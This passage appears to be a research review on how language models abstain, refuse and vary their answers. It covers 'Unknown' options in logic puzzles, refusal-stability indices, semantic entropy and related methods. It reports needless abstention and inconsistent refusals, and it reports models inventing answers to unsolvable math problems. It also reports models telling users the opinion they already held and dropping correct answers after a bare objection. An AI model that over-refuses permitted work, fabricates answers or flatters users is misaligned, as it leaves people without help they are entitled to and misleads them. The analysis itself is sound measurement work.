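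When a model abstained on a puzzle, Ling and colleagues gave it the same puzzle three more times. In 66.1% of cases (by coincidence the same figure as the forced score), the model chose "Unknown" all three times. If abstention had been equally likely on every puzzle and every attempt, the figure would have been 8.2%. The result rules out random noise as the main cause, but a model whose credence stays below its threshold would also decline every time.

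The forced rerun also gave the model a second attempt and a strong hint that "Unknown" was wrong. The prompt included the model's earlier reasoning, an instruction to pay more attention and a statement that the puzzle "can be reasoned out". Part of the 66% may therefore reflect work done during the rerun.

The scores behind the average also range from 52.5% to 83.4% across the six combinations of model and puzzle set. The lowest is for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, the combination that produced about a third of all the abstentions. Ling and colleagues call this case the clearest evidence against genuine uncertainty, because the model abstained on more puzzles than it had solved without the option. But 52.5% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, so "Unknown" was a fair description of the model's position on these puzzles.

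### What a threshold does not explain

GPT-5.4-nano answered 50.6% of the questions correctly on LogiQA, the multiple-choice test of logical reasoning, but chose "Unknown" for 5.6% of them. On FOLIO, it could solve 84.2% of the puzzles and chose "Unknown" for 22.2%. With a single confidence threshold, the model should abstain more often on LogiQA, the harder set, unless it is far more overconfident there than on FOLIO.

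A threshold also doesn't explain the random words. A model that is 66% sure of "true" has no reason to output "Cerulean" unless it takes that word to mean something. The models also never gave their own inability as a reason for abstaining, which an unsure model should have done at least some of the time.

The wording of the prompts may explain all three results. When Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" to the FLD puzzles, they also changed the instruction to ask whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined given the facts". "Unknown" is therefore a claim about the puzzle, that the facts don't settle it. The instruction still included "undetermined" when the third option was "Cerulean", so a model could match the odd word to the only category without a label. The experiment shows that models can do this matching. To show that any extra option triggers abstention, the researchers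 would have to offer "Cerulean" without mentioning "undetermined" anywhere.

The multiple-choice prompt only added a fifth option. It didn't suggest that a question might have no answer, and medical exam questions normally have a right one. This reading also makes the models' explanations less surprising, because a model that has just labelled a puzzle undetermined would, to be consistent, attribute its choice to insufficient information.

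Many of the "Unknown" replies may therefore be wrong answers, which a model could give with high confidence. In one FLD puzzle, a chain of four deductions shows that Kendra is "presidential". GPT-5.4-nano found the chain when it wasn't given the third option. When it was, the model noted that one link was not among the stated facts, didn't try to derive it, and concluded that nothing followed. Ling and colleagues reasonably describe this as the option cutting the proof short. However, a model that stops too early and concludes that no proof exists because it hasn't found one has made an error about the puzzle, and it may not have worked out the answer by then.

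The same model will answer a puzzle or decline it depending on which options the prompt offers, so the number of "Unknown" replies doesn't measure how many puzzles the model is unable to answer. A change from "Unknown" to "true" doesn't show that the model is incoherent either, because a model that has to pick one of two labels may pick the more likely one without being committed to it.

### Looking for the answer before the output

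If a model had the right answer and then withheld it, its reasoning text might contain traces of that answer. Ling and colleagues looked for them with DeBERTa, a smaller language model trained to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another. DeBERTa judged whether the reasoning implied that the conclusion was true, false or neither. When "Unknown" became available, the accuracy of the final answers fell by about 20 points over all the puzzles, but the share of reasoning texts from which DeBERTa failed to recover the right label rose only from 34.4% to 37.0%.

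The texts from the abstained puzzles don't support the apparent explanation that the reasoning stays sound while the final answer goes wrong. DeBERTa classified 40.6% of those texts as supporting the correct label, 37.4% as supporting the opposite label and the rest as supporting neither. Among the texts classified as supporting either label, 52.0% supported the correct one, which is about an even split. The researchers acknowledge this in their appendix and base their argument on the forced rerun instead.

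One of Ling and colleagues' examples shows how easily such a reading can go wrong. A FOLIO puzzle asks whether Jack is "a thing and an iPhone", and the correct label is false. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that the premises don't force Jack to be an iPhone, and it chose "Uncertain", the FOLIO version of the third option. Ling and colleagues count this reasoning as having reached "false", but showing that a statement doesn't follow from the premises doesn't show that it is false. The label depends on reading the premise that Jack is "either a human or a phone" to mean that he can't be both. The model never took that step, so its reasoning is consistent with its final answer.

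The researchers also examined the internal states of Olmo-3-7B, whose weights are public. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and a technique called the logit lens converts the internal state at each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Adding the "UNKNOWN" option sharply raised that word's score in the last eight of 33 layers. The average rise, measured in log-odds against the other two answers, was 13.9 in a version trained on example instructions and responses, 4.7 in the base version without that training, and 0.63 in a version trained from the base by reward alone.

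Ling and colleagues describe this as a late override of a correct answer. They infer that the correct answer was there from the late timing of the rise in the abstention word's score and from the forced rerun, but they did not check whether the middle layers favoured the right label. A word's score is also bound to rise when the prompt starts listing it as a permitted answer. And the score barely differed between puzzles on which the model abstained and those it got wrong even without the option to abstain.

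The difference between the three versions is more informative, since it suggests that instruction training makes a model more likely to answer "UNKNOWN" when a prompt offers that option. The Gemma models give some support to this. In the two smaller ones, instruction training raised accuracy on FLD but also raised needless abstention, by 0.8 to 1.5 points for each point of accuracy gained. In the two larger ones, accuracy still rose but the extra abstention largely disappeared. Ling and colleagues suggest that training examples reward "I don't know" equally whether a question has no answer or is merely too hard, so a model doesn't learn to tell the two apart.

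### Thresholds that come from training

The confidence a model needs before answering should rise with the penalty for a mistake. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this by telling 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Whatever the stated penalty, the models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. These models are old, and recent ones decline much more on tests such as AA-Omniscience. But the result makes it harder to argue that the models in Ling and colleagues' study were weighing the consequences of errors, since the prompts in that study included no penalty.

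Training had much more influence than prompting. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. They call the method Reinforced Hesitation, and it consists of using the scoring rule above as the training reward. The copies differed in little but the penalty λ:

| Penalty in training | Resulting behaviour |
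|---|---|
| 0 | Almost never declined, about 15% wrong |
| 1, 2 or 5 | Declined selectively, under 2% wrong |
| 10 | Declined over 95% of hard puzzles and about 10% of easy ones, under 1% wrong |
| 20 | Declined everything |

An "I don't know" from the copy with a penalty of 1 is evidence that the puzzle is hard for the model, but from the copy with a penalty of 20 it carries no information about the puzzle. The copy with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of the easy puzzles at around step 80, but only about 10% by step 300. Someone evaluating it at step 80 would have concluded that it didn't know the answers to most easy puzzles, when it was declining largely because it hadn't yet learned to balance the reward.

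A model can also decline a question on one attempt and answer it correctly on another. When a copy declined, Mohamadi and colleagues gave it the same prompt again, since random sampling could produce different reasoning. For the copy with a penalty of 1, allowing up to 64 attempts reduced abstention from 19.5% to 0.5% and raised the share of correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5%. So correct answers replaced about 15 of the 19 percentage points of abstentions that disappeared. Unlike in the forced rerun, the copy could still decline on every attempt, so it answered only when its reasoning got far enough. Many of its abstentions therefore came from failed attempts at puzzles it could solve.

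### How well abstention tracks error

If prompts and training can move the threshold, the number of abstentions is weak evidence of whether a model declines the right questions. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that does not depend on the threshold. They call it the Refusal Index, using "refusal" to mean abstention. The index is the rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that the model will decline a question and the probability that it will get the question wrong. It is 1 if sorting the questions by either probability gives the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and negative if the model tends to decline the questions it would get right.

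Measuring these probabilities directly would take many runs per question, so Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation from two passes. The model may decline questions in the first pass, but must answer those questions in the second. This shows, for each question, whether the model declined at first and whether its answer, from either pass, was wrong.

To get from these facts to a correlation, they use a statistical model called a Gaussian copula. It assumes that every question has two hidden scores, one for the tendency to decline and one for the tendency to err, which together follow a bell-shaped distribution with correlation ρ. The model declines when the first score passes a cut-off and errs when the second passes another. The overall rates of declining and error fix the cut-offs, and the researchers choose the ρ that best fits the number of questions with both outcomes. They then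 convert it to a rank correlation:

$$\rho_S = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{\rho}{2}\right)$$

Take 100 questions, of which the model declines 50 and would get 50 wrong:

| | Wrong once answered | Right once answered |
|---|---|---|
| Declined in the first pass | 35 | 15 |
| Answered in the first pass | 15 | 35 |

If declining had nothing to do with error, about 25 questions would fall in each cell. With both rates at one half, both cut-offs are zero, and the copula gives the share of questions that are both declined and wrong as

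$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi} = 0.35$$

This gives ρ = sin(0.2π) ≈ 0.59, and the conversion gives a Refusal Index of about 0.57.

On SimpleQA, the 16 models Pan and colleagues tested scored between 0.12 (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) and 0.52 (Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku) on the index. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined 93% of the questions, and GPT-4.1, which scored 0.28, declined 6%. A reader could not have inferred from these rates how well either model chose which questions to decline. Accuracy was also a weak guide, accounting for about a quarter of the variation in the index. The 0.25 reported for Gemma-3-12B is questionable because it lies outside its own published confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.19.

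Pan and colleagues tested only five of the models on the other four datasets. The average index was 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia and 0.56 on questions with a misleading text attached. It was lower when the supplied documents contradicted each other (0.24) or lacked the answer (0.32). Questions in those last two tests have no correct answers, so the researchers mixed them with equal numbers of Wikipedia questions, which makes the figures harder to interpret.

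The index largely separates how well a model declines from how often it declines. When the researchers used four prompts that called for different amounts of caution, the index varied much less than the usual measures that combine accuracy and abstention. It also agreed well with a more computationally intensive method that asks each question 100 times. The claim that it ranks models consistently has weaker support. Across eight test settings, agreement between its rankings was 0.47, compared with 0.87 for plain accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random rankings would score 0.25.

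The same calculation gives an index of about 0.51 for Abstention Inflation, using the overall rates Ling and colleagues report for the logic puzzles. They also report separate rerun scores for two of the six combinations, which give about 0.35 for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD and 0.6 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on FOLIO. These figures are rough and come from a different kind of task, and the hint in the rerun prompt probably lowered them. Even so, they are similar to the better results on SimpleQA. The models chose "Unknown" too often on these puzzles, but their choices still helped predict where they would go wrong.

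But a model can have a perfect index and still be incoherent. Suppose there are 100 claims like "this bridge opened before 1900". Two models are asked about each claim and, separately, about its negation, which makes 200 questions. Both models answer both questions correctly for 50 of the claims and decline both for the other 50. In the forced rerun, the first model consistently accepts either the claim or its negation for each of the remaining 50 claims. It picks correctly for 25 of them, so 50 of its 100 forced answers are wrong. The second model accepts both the claim and its negation every time. One answer in each pair must be wrong, so it also gets 50 wrong.

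Both models declined 100 questions, got 50 of those wrong when forced to answer, and made no mistakes on the questions they chose to answer. The estimated Refusal Index is 1 for both, although one model was guessing coherently and the other contradicted itself on every claim it had declined. The forced answers show this difference, but the index uses only whether each answer is right.

### Registering that a problem is unsolvable, and answering anyway

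A model can also fail in the opposite direction. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five small reasoning models math problems that the creators of the dataset had made unsolvable, for instance by deleting a necessary number. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to output "I don't know" if information was missing. On the test set of 284 such problems, the results were:

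| Model | "I don't know" | Made-up answer | No conclusion within 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 36.9% | 25.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 17.9% | 27.8% |

One problem used an operation, written ⊗, without defining it. A model wrote that the definition was missing, tried another idea, and repeated this cycle until it ran out of tokens. An evaluator who counted only explicit statements of ignorance as abstentions would miss this reply, while one who counted every reply without an answer would include it.

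Liu and colleagues then interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model never finished, it output "I don't know" at least once. The same happened in a smaller but notable share of the cases where a model made up an answer. When the researchers asked at each point why the problem had no solution, the models usually gave the correct reason at least once, but that prompt is leading because it states that the problem can't be solved. The "I don't know" results are better evidence, but a model that is interrupted many times has many chances to output "I don't know".

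Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to separate solvable problems from unsolvable ones. Most were over 80% accurate by the end of the models' reasoning. The classifiers also worked on a second dataset they had not been trained on, so they were probably not just relying on quirks of the first. But by the end of its reasoning, a model may already have written that information is missing, so the classifier could be detecting that text.

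"Knowingly" is therefore a strong word for what happened. A model that outputs "I don't know" halfway through and "6" at the end may have changed its verdict, which would be a form of instability, or it may have filled the gap with an assumption to finish the task. It would be incoherent if it were committed at the same time to the problem having no solution and to the solution being 6, but interrupting it at different moments can't show that.

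The experiments show that these models could have declined more often. When a classifier flagged a problem as probably unsolvable, Liu and colleagues inserted a reminder that information might be missing and cut the reasoning short. The rate of "I don't know" on unsolvable problems rose from 16.9% to 60.9% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 54.2% to 78.2% for Qwen3-14B. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by less than two points for both models.

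## What does it mean when a model refuses a request only some of the time?

A model that refuses a request in some runs and complies in others isn't necessarily uncertain about any fact, because a refusal comes from a rule or policy. The request may be close to the limit of what the rule allows, or the model may apply the rule inconsistently. The first case resembles uncertainty and the second resembles incoherence, but the test for a refusal policy is whether it treats similar cases the same way, not whether it obeys the laws of probability.

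### How often refusals change

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine a model's output). Each model received every request 20 times, at four temperatures with five runs each. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a request's replies that fall in the most common category:

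$$\mathrm{SSI} = \frac{\max(n_{\text{refuse}},\ n_{\text{partial}},\ n_{\text{comply}})}{20}$$

A request with 20 refusals scores 1, and one with 2 refusals, 11 partial replies and 7 full ones scores 0.55.

| Model | Average index | Requests that changed category at least once | Share of replies that were refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 79.3% |
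| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 81.3% |

The changes were more common at higher temperatures. Across five runs at a temperature of zero, an average of 7.8% of requests changed category, compared with 19.4% at a temperature of 1.

Larsen also sorted the requests by topic, using keywords. The 112 copyright requests had an average index of 0.568, while the 15 self-harm requests averaged 0.990. Larsen suggests that training gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves it unclear whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. A small model may also not have memorized the passage it is asked to reproduce, so some of its partial replies may be due to missing knowledge rather than policy. The topic figures are rough. They imply 132 requests with an index below 0.8 in copyright, hacking and misinformation alone, but the highest total Larsen reports for any model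 is about 125, so the topics probably overlap.

Part of the variation came from the judge. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 produced the same text in all five runs at temperature zero, yet the judge labelled the identical replies inconsistently for 9 of them. Such errors add up over repeated runs because a single wrong label can make a stable request count as changing. A judge that mislabelled 1% of replies at random would make 18% of stable requests appear to change over 20 runs, although real errors probably cluster on ambiguous replies and so affect fewer requests. For the two models whose replies a second judge also labelled, the share of changing requests fell from 26.8% to 17.5% when Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed.

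Many of the changes were also mild. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests with changing responses fell from 24.9% to 11.4% across the four models. More than half of the requests with changing responses had therefore only moved between refusal and partial compliance.

These models are small and old, but larger ones vary too. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from public test sets to six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jordan then repeated each refused prompt four times, leaving out the clearly harmful ones. Depending on the model, between 9 and 144 prompts drew both refusals and other replies. Jordan's later experiments used 399 such cases, about 9% of the roughly 4,500 refusals repeated. The 9% figure doesn't show that large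 models are steadier than Larsen's, because the prompts were different and four repeats are less likely to reveal a change than 20. Jordan separately logged refusals that came from a classifier the provider runs alongside the model, rather than from the model itself.

### A noisy standard or unlike treatment?

On the noisy-standard reading, each request has a severity, and the model refuses those above a fixed limit. Random sampling makes the limit inexact, so the model may refuse a request near it on one attempt and answer the same request on another, while its response to other requests stays the same. On the unlike-treatment reading, the response also depends on factors unrelated to severity, such as phrasing, and no single ordering of requests by severity fits the model's refusals.

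Larsen favours something like a noisy standard. Within each model, the requests that got full compliance more often had a lower stability index (rank correlations of −0.47 to −0.70), which Larsen describes as wavering on borderline requests. But the compliance rate and the index are calculated from the same 20 replies to each request. A request refused all 20 times has a compliance rate of 0 and an index of 1, and replacing one refusal with a full answer lowers the index to 0.95. So for models that refuse about 80% of the time or more, a negative correlation is close to guaranteed.

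Item response theory, a method from educational testing, makes the noisy standard precise. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, apply it to safety tests. For refusals, their formula is

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where *θ* is the model's strictness, *b* is how strict a model must be to refuse this request half the time, and *a* is how sharply the chance of refusal rises around that point. A more severe request has a lower *b*. Now suppose a model refuses one wording of a request in a share *p* of its runs, with *p* strictly between 0 and 1. Setting

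$$b = \theta - \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

reproduces that share exactly, whatever it is. More repeats will give a better estimate of *p*, but they can never count against a noisy standard.

Repeating one wording can also fail to reveal that a model treats similar requests differently. If a model always refuses a question from a nurse and always answers the same question from a teacher, both versions have a stability index of 1.

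To separate the two readings, an evaluator needs requests whose relative severity is known in advance. Two paraphrases should be equally severe, and a request for more dangerous detail should be more severe than the same request without it. The evaluator then has to repeat each version several times. Here are three invented models, each tested on requests A and B in two wordings:

| Share of runs refused | A, plain | B, plain | A, formal | B, formal |
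|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy standard, wording has no effect | 50% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Noisy standard, stricter with formal wording | 50% | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Unlike treatment | 50% | 80% | 90% | 30% |

All three rows look identical if the evaluator uses only the plain wording. In the middle row, formal wording makes the model stricter overall, which may be a fault, but B still ranks as more severe than A. In the bottom row, the order reverses, so no fixed severities for A and B can fit the results.

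### What paired and reworded requests have shown

Refusals partly follow a common scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared up to 192 models on eight safety tests, and models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones that looked harmful. But a single scale explained only 47% of the variance between models' scores, while three scales explained 77%. One of the three covers truthfulness, which we wouldn't expect to match strictness. Another covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two tests scored by searching replies for set phrases, so that scale may partly reflect the scoring method.

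Models that disagree about the order of severity aren't necessarily incoherent, since each could follow its own order consistently. To examine individual models, the researchers used a statistic that measures how badly a model's responses fit the order estimated from all the models. They then told some models to be as cautious as possible. The statistic flagged 90% of runs when this instruction applied to only one category of harm, 97% when it applied only in the presence of a trigger phrase, and 35% when it applied to every request. It therefore detected selective strictness much more often than general strictness, although it would also flag a model with an unusual but consistent policy.

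Most studies of reworded prompts can't yet separate random variation from an effect of the wording. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) treats contradictory decisions on close paraphrases as a failure separate from refusing too often, and reports cases where stricter refusal did not bring more inconsistency. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused over 94% of reworded prompts, but about a third of the original prompts had at least one rewording that the model didn't refuse. Chance alone could produce this apparent sensitivity to wording if each prompt had seven rewordings and each rewording had an independent 6% chance of not being refused.

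In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested larger models on 300 requests, each in three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 were consistent across the wordings for 87% to 89% of requests, and GPT-5.2 for 75%. Gondil concludes that models usually lean clearly toward complying or refusing, because almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But with one reply to each of three wordings, the rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so almost no request could fall in that range. The test also doesn't show that wording caused the inconsistencies, because a model that refuses a request half the time will often give mixed replies to three identical copies of it.

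Gondil's results show that a researcher's idea of which requests are borderline may not match the model's. The models refused only 0.3% of the requests labelled "borderline" but 57% of those labelled "likely harmful". The models also rated each request's harmfulness from 1 to 5. A researcher could rank the requests by a model's own ratings and check its refusals against that ranking, but Gondil used the ratings to explain why models mispredicted their own behaviour.

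In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), three models refused 127 of 618 items (20.6%) that they had labelled as not mobilizing people politically. If their rule were to refuse only mobilizing material, they would be treating like items differently. However, the result is provisional because the labels came from Chinese prompts and the refusals from English ones, and the change of language could explain it. The models may also have refused for other reasons.

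There is better evidence that context can shift refusals in a consistent direction. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more requests when the prompt claimed a legal role, such as being a lawyer. Paraphrasing the claim preserved the effect. Llama refused 11 of 200 requests with one version of the lawyer prefix and 12 with the other, while Apertus refused 34 with the original and 57 with the paraphrase. Both models refused far fewer without a prefix. Random flips wouldn't consistently increase refusals. But these totals would look the same whether the claim made the model stricter about everything or changed which requests it treated as worst. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) has the same limitation. It found that several older models refused more often when the prompt didn't insist on an answer.

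### Contested moral and political questions

Political opinions are hard to rank by severity, but an evaluator can still check whether a model answers a question for one person and declines it for another. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, did this in 7,500 conversations with six assistants. The scripted users were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed in small talk. Each then asked for the assistant's opinion and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda counts any reply that takes no position as a refusal, so the category is closer to non-answers in general.

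On abortion, Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and with almost no one else. Someone who repeated only the conservative user's conversation would see mixed replies and might attribute them to noise in Claude's standard for answering. The difference between users shows up only when the test also varies the user's identity. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, which declined to predict poll results for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump.

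Gemma declined to take a position on abortion for every type of user, while GPT answered them all and gave each the opinion they already held. Both were consistent about whether to answer, so a model with a low refusal rate can still take very inconsistent positions. The assistants were also cautious only on some topics, since all six agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

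Whether a model refuses can also depend on how the user reaches it. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to score an ethnonationalist pseudo-scientific claim. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs through its website but gave a score of 25 every time through the API. Each set of replies was consistent, and the difference may come from instructions or filters that the website adds. By contrast, GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 API runs and gave scores near 17 in the others, even at temperature zero.

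Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, measured stability and consistency separately. They asked ten models survey questions on 20 topics, five times each, and always offered "Refused" as an option. Answers on two-sided topics ran from −1 for one side to 1 for the other. The consistency score is 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's average answers across a topic. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.99 for stability, meaning it gave nearly the same answers on repeats, but its answers swung from one side to the other between questions on the same topic, and its consistency score of 0.36 was the lowest of the ten. This could be incoherence, but the questions weren't paraphrases of each other, and a person can coherently favour free speech in one case and limits on it in another.

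Declining can also improve a model's consistency score. Kour and colleagues count refusals as neutral, with a value of 0, when they measure how strongly a model takes sides. If the consistency score does the same, a model that refused every question would get a perfect score. Kour and colleagues found that models with stronger opinions were less consistent, with a correlation of about −0.9, but part of that correlation is arithmetic, because answers close to 0 can't be far apart.

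Among newer models, the refusal rate is a poor guide to even-handedness, meaning how equally a model treats requests from opposing political sides. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives these figures:

| Model | Even-handedness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% |
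| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% |

Gemini and DeepSeek refused about equally often, but their even-handedness scores differed by nine points. Gemini and GPT-5.5 were almost equally even-handed, even though they refused at different rates.

Models seldom decline to answer moral dilemmas. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) let models choose to flip a coin between two patients, and also tried a more explicit way of offering indecision. The models rarely took the option and were undecided far less often than people were. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) likewise found that larger and newer models, including GPT-5.1, usually put nearly all their probability on one action in each scenario. The paper suggests that training on human preferences penalizes non-committal replies. If so, a firm answer may show only that training discouraged the model from declining. An evaluator would still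 have to reword the dilemma to see whether the model's choice stays the same.

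## Do varying answers show uncertainty or inconsistency?

Researchers at Washington State University asked ChatGPT to judge more than 700 scientific claims as true or false, giving it each claim ten times in identical words. For several claims, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times. The lead researcher, Mesut Cicek, called this inconsistency (HealthDay, *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims*, 2026). Many researchers who study model confidence would call it uncertainty. They ask a model the same question many times and, if the answers disagree, infer that the model is unsure.

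### How repeated answers become a measure of uncertainty

The best-known method of this kind is semantic entropy. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, Farquhar and colleagues brought it to a wide audience in *Nature* in 2024, and many current methods descend from it. It has three steps:

1. The evaluator asks the model one question several times, with the temperature above zero so that the answers can differ.
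2. A language model groups the answers by meaning. "It opened in 1897" and "1897" go together because each implies the other.
3. The evaluator computes the entropy of the groups, which measures how spread out the answers are.

In its simplest form, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. Suppose a model gives ten answers to "When did this bridge open?" and five of them amount to 1897, three to 1902 and two to 1911. Then

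$$H = -(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 1.03$$

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A developer can choose a cut-off above which the system declines to answer. Grouping errors would also change the entropy. If the grouping model wrongly put one of the five 1897 answers in its own group, the entropy would rise to 1.28.

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) use two simpler measures, the share of the most common answer (0.5 here) and its lead over the second most common (0.2). They state that both measures assume that more consistent answers mean higher confidence.

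### Two models with the same split

Two different models could produce the 5/3/2 split. Model A has a credence of 0.5 in 1897, 0.3 in 1902 and 0.2 in 1911, and each run draws an answer with those probabilities. Model B always answers 1897 to questions in English, 1902 to questions in French, and 1911 when the user has just objected to another date. If the evaluator pools five English runs, three French runs and two runs with an objection, the expected split for both models is 5/3/2, with an entropy of 1.03.

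Ten runs in each setting would distinguish Model A from Model B. In every setting, Model A's entropy would stay near 1.03 and Model B's would be 0. Evaluators normally measure semantic entropy on one prompt, so Model B would look certain and they would miss that its answer depends on the language of the question.

Real models do give different answers in different contexts. The Russian news report *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026) describes a test of 33 models on climate questions by researchers from University College London and UNESCO. On nearly half the questions, the same model gave different answers in different languages. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers used 13 languages. If a model had an independent 5% chance of departing from its usual answer in each language, about 49% of questions would get at least one different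 answer.

The same researchers also argued with 15 of the models about common misconceptions, such as the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main cause of climate change. The models' accuracy fell by 30–35% after several rounds. When a model changed its answer, it usually did so after the first objection, which amounted to "I don't think that's right". Random sampling affected the answers both before and after the objections, so it can't explain the fall. An unsure model might reasonably give some weight to an objection, but the first one contained no argument.

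Uncertainty is an even less plausible explanation for varying answers when the claim is obviously false. The Financial Express article *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident* describes an experiment in which researchers repeated false statements, such as "a square has five sides", up to 50 times in one chat. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of 100 statements at first, but in 34 of the 100 sequences it rejected a statement, then accepted it, then rejected it again. GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed the false statements only about 0.08% of the time.

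Even irrelevant text in a prompt can change a model's answers. Zhou and colleagues asked models factual questions 16 times each, with and without documents in the prompt. They treated agreement among the answers as confidence and computed the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness (lower is better). On English questions, a Llama model scored 0.127 with no documents and 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones. When one of the ten was relevant, the score improved to 0.026. On Chinese questions, irrelevant documents made little difference to a Qwen model (0.250 without, 0.261 with). Irrelevant documents also led models to decline questions that they could otherwise answer. The spread of a model's answers to a question in one prompt may therefore differ from the spread for the same question in another.

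### When a changed answer becomes "I don't know"

*Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) uses just two answers to decide when a system should decline. The model answers a multiple-choice question with four options, then answers it again with "I don't know" added as an option at a random position. If the model picks the same answer both times, the system keeps it. Otherwise, the system outputs "I don't know".

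They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions, which ranged from common sense to graduate-level subjects, with 100 questions from each set. Their averages imply these shares of all questions:

| Outcome | First answer only | Second Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.8% | 50.4% |
| Wrong answer | 40.2% | 20.1% |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 29.5% |

The method removed half of the wrong answers and about a sixth of the right ones. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal combine these effects in a measure called composite risk, which adds the remaining wrong answers to the right answers that the system discarded. The method reduced this risk from 40.25% to 29.44%. The best alternative they tried, in which the model checks its own answer, reached 32.56%. The gains were largest where the models did worst, partly because a model with more wrong answers has more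 of them to remove.

These gains are useful to anyone who wants a small model to make fewer mistakes. But when used as a measurement, the method counts unstable answers as abstentions by definition, even though the models rarely chose "I don't know" themselves. On one set of difficult questions, Qwen switched from a wrong answer to "I don't know" twice and to another option 21 times. A model that picks B and then D has given an answer both times, but the system outputs a non-answer. A benchmark of the finished system would show about 29 abstentions per 100 questions, without showing that the model itself had produced few of them.

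Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal interpret the switching as uncertainty, arguing that a model that has learned an answer will choose it consistently. But the extra option also changed the position of the other options, so a model that tends to pick a particular letter could switch because of that. None of their comparison methods repeats the question with only the original four options in a new order. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the switching came from uncertainty about the answer and how much from the options' new positions.

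Their results after further training also suggest that switching answers and confidence are different things. They trained two of the models on this kind of question, which made them more confident. Methods based on the entropy of the output tokens then lost most of their value, lowering composite risk by at most 2.5 points. Second Guess still lowered it by about 8 points, because the models kept switching answers even though their token probabilities showed less doubt.

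A stable answer doesn't show that a model knows, either. On average, only 68.4% of the answers that passed the check were right. A model that accepts both a claim and its negation would also pass, as long as it did so both times.

### The assumption behind sampling

Methods that treat a spread of answers as uncertainty need a link between how often a model gives an answer and how strongly it believes that answer. Matta and colleagues write the link down as an explicit assumption:

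$$g([x], \cdot) = c([x], \cdot)$$

Here [*x*] is a question in any wording, *g* is the distribution of the model's sampled answers, and *c* is its distribution of credence over the possible answers. If the two distributions are equal, a model that answers 1897 in half its runs has a credence of 0.5 in 1897.

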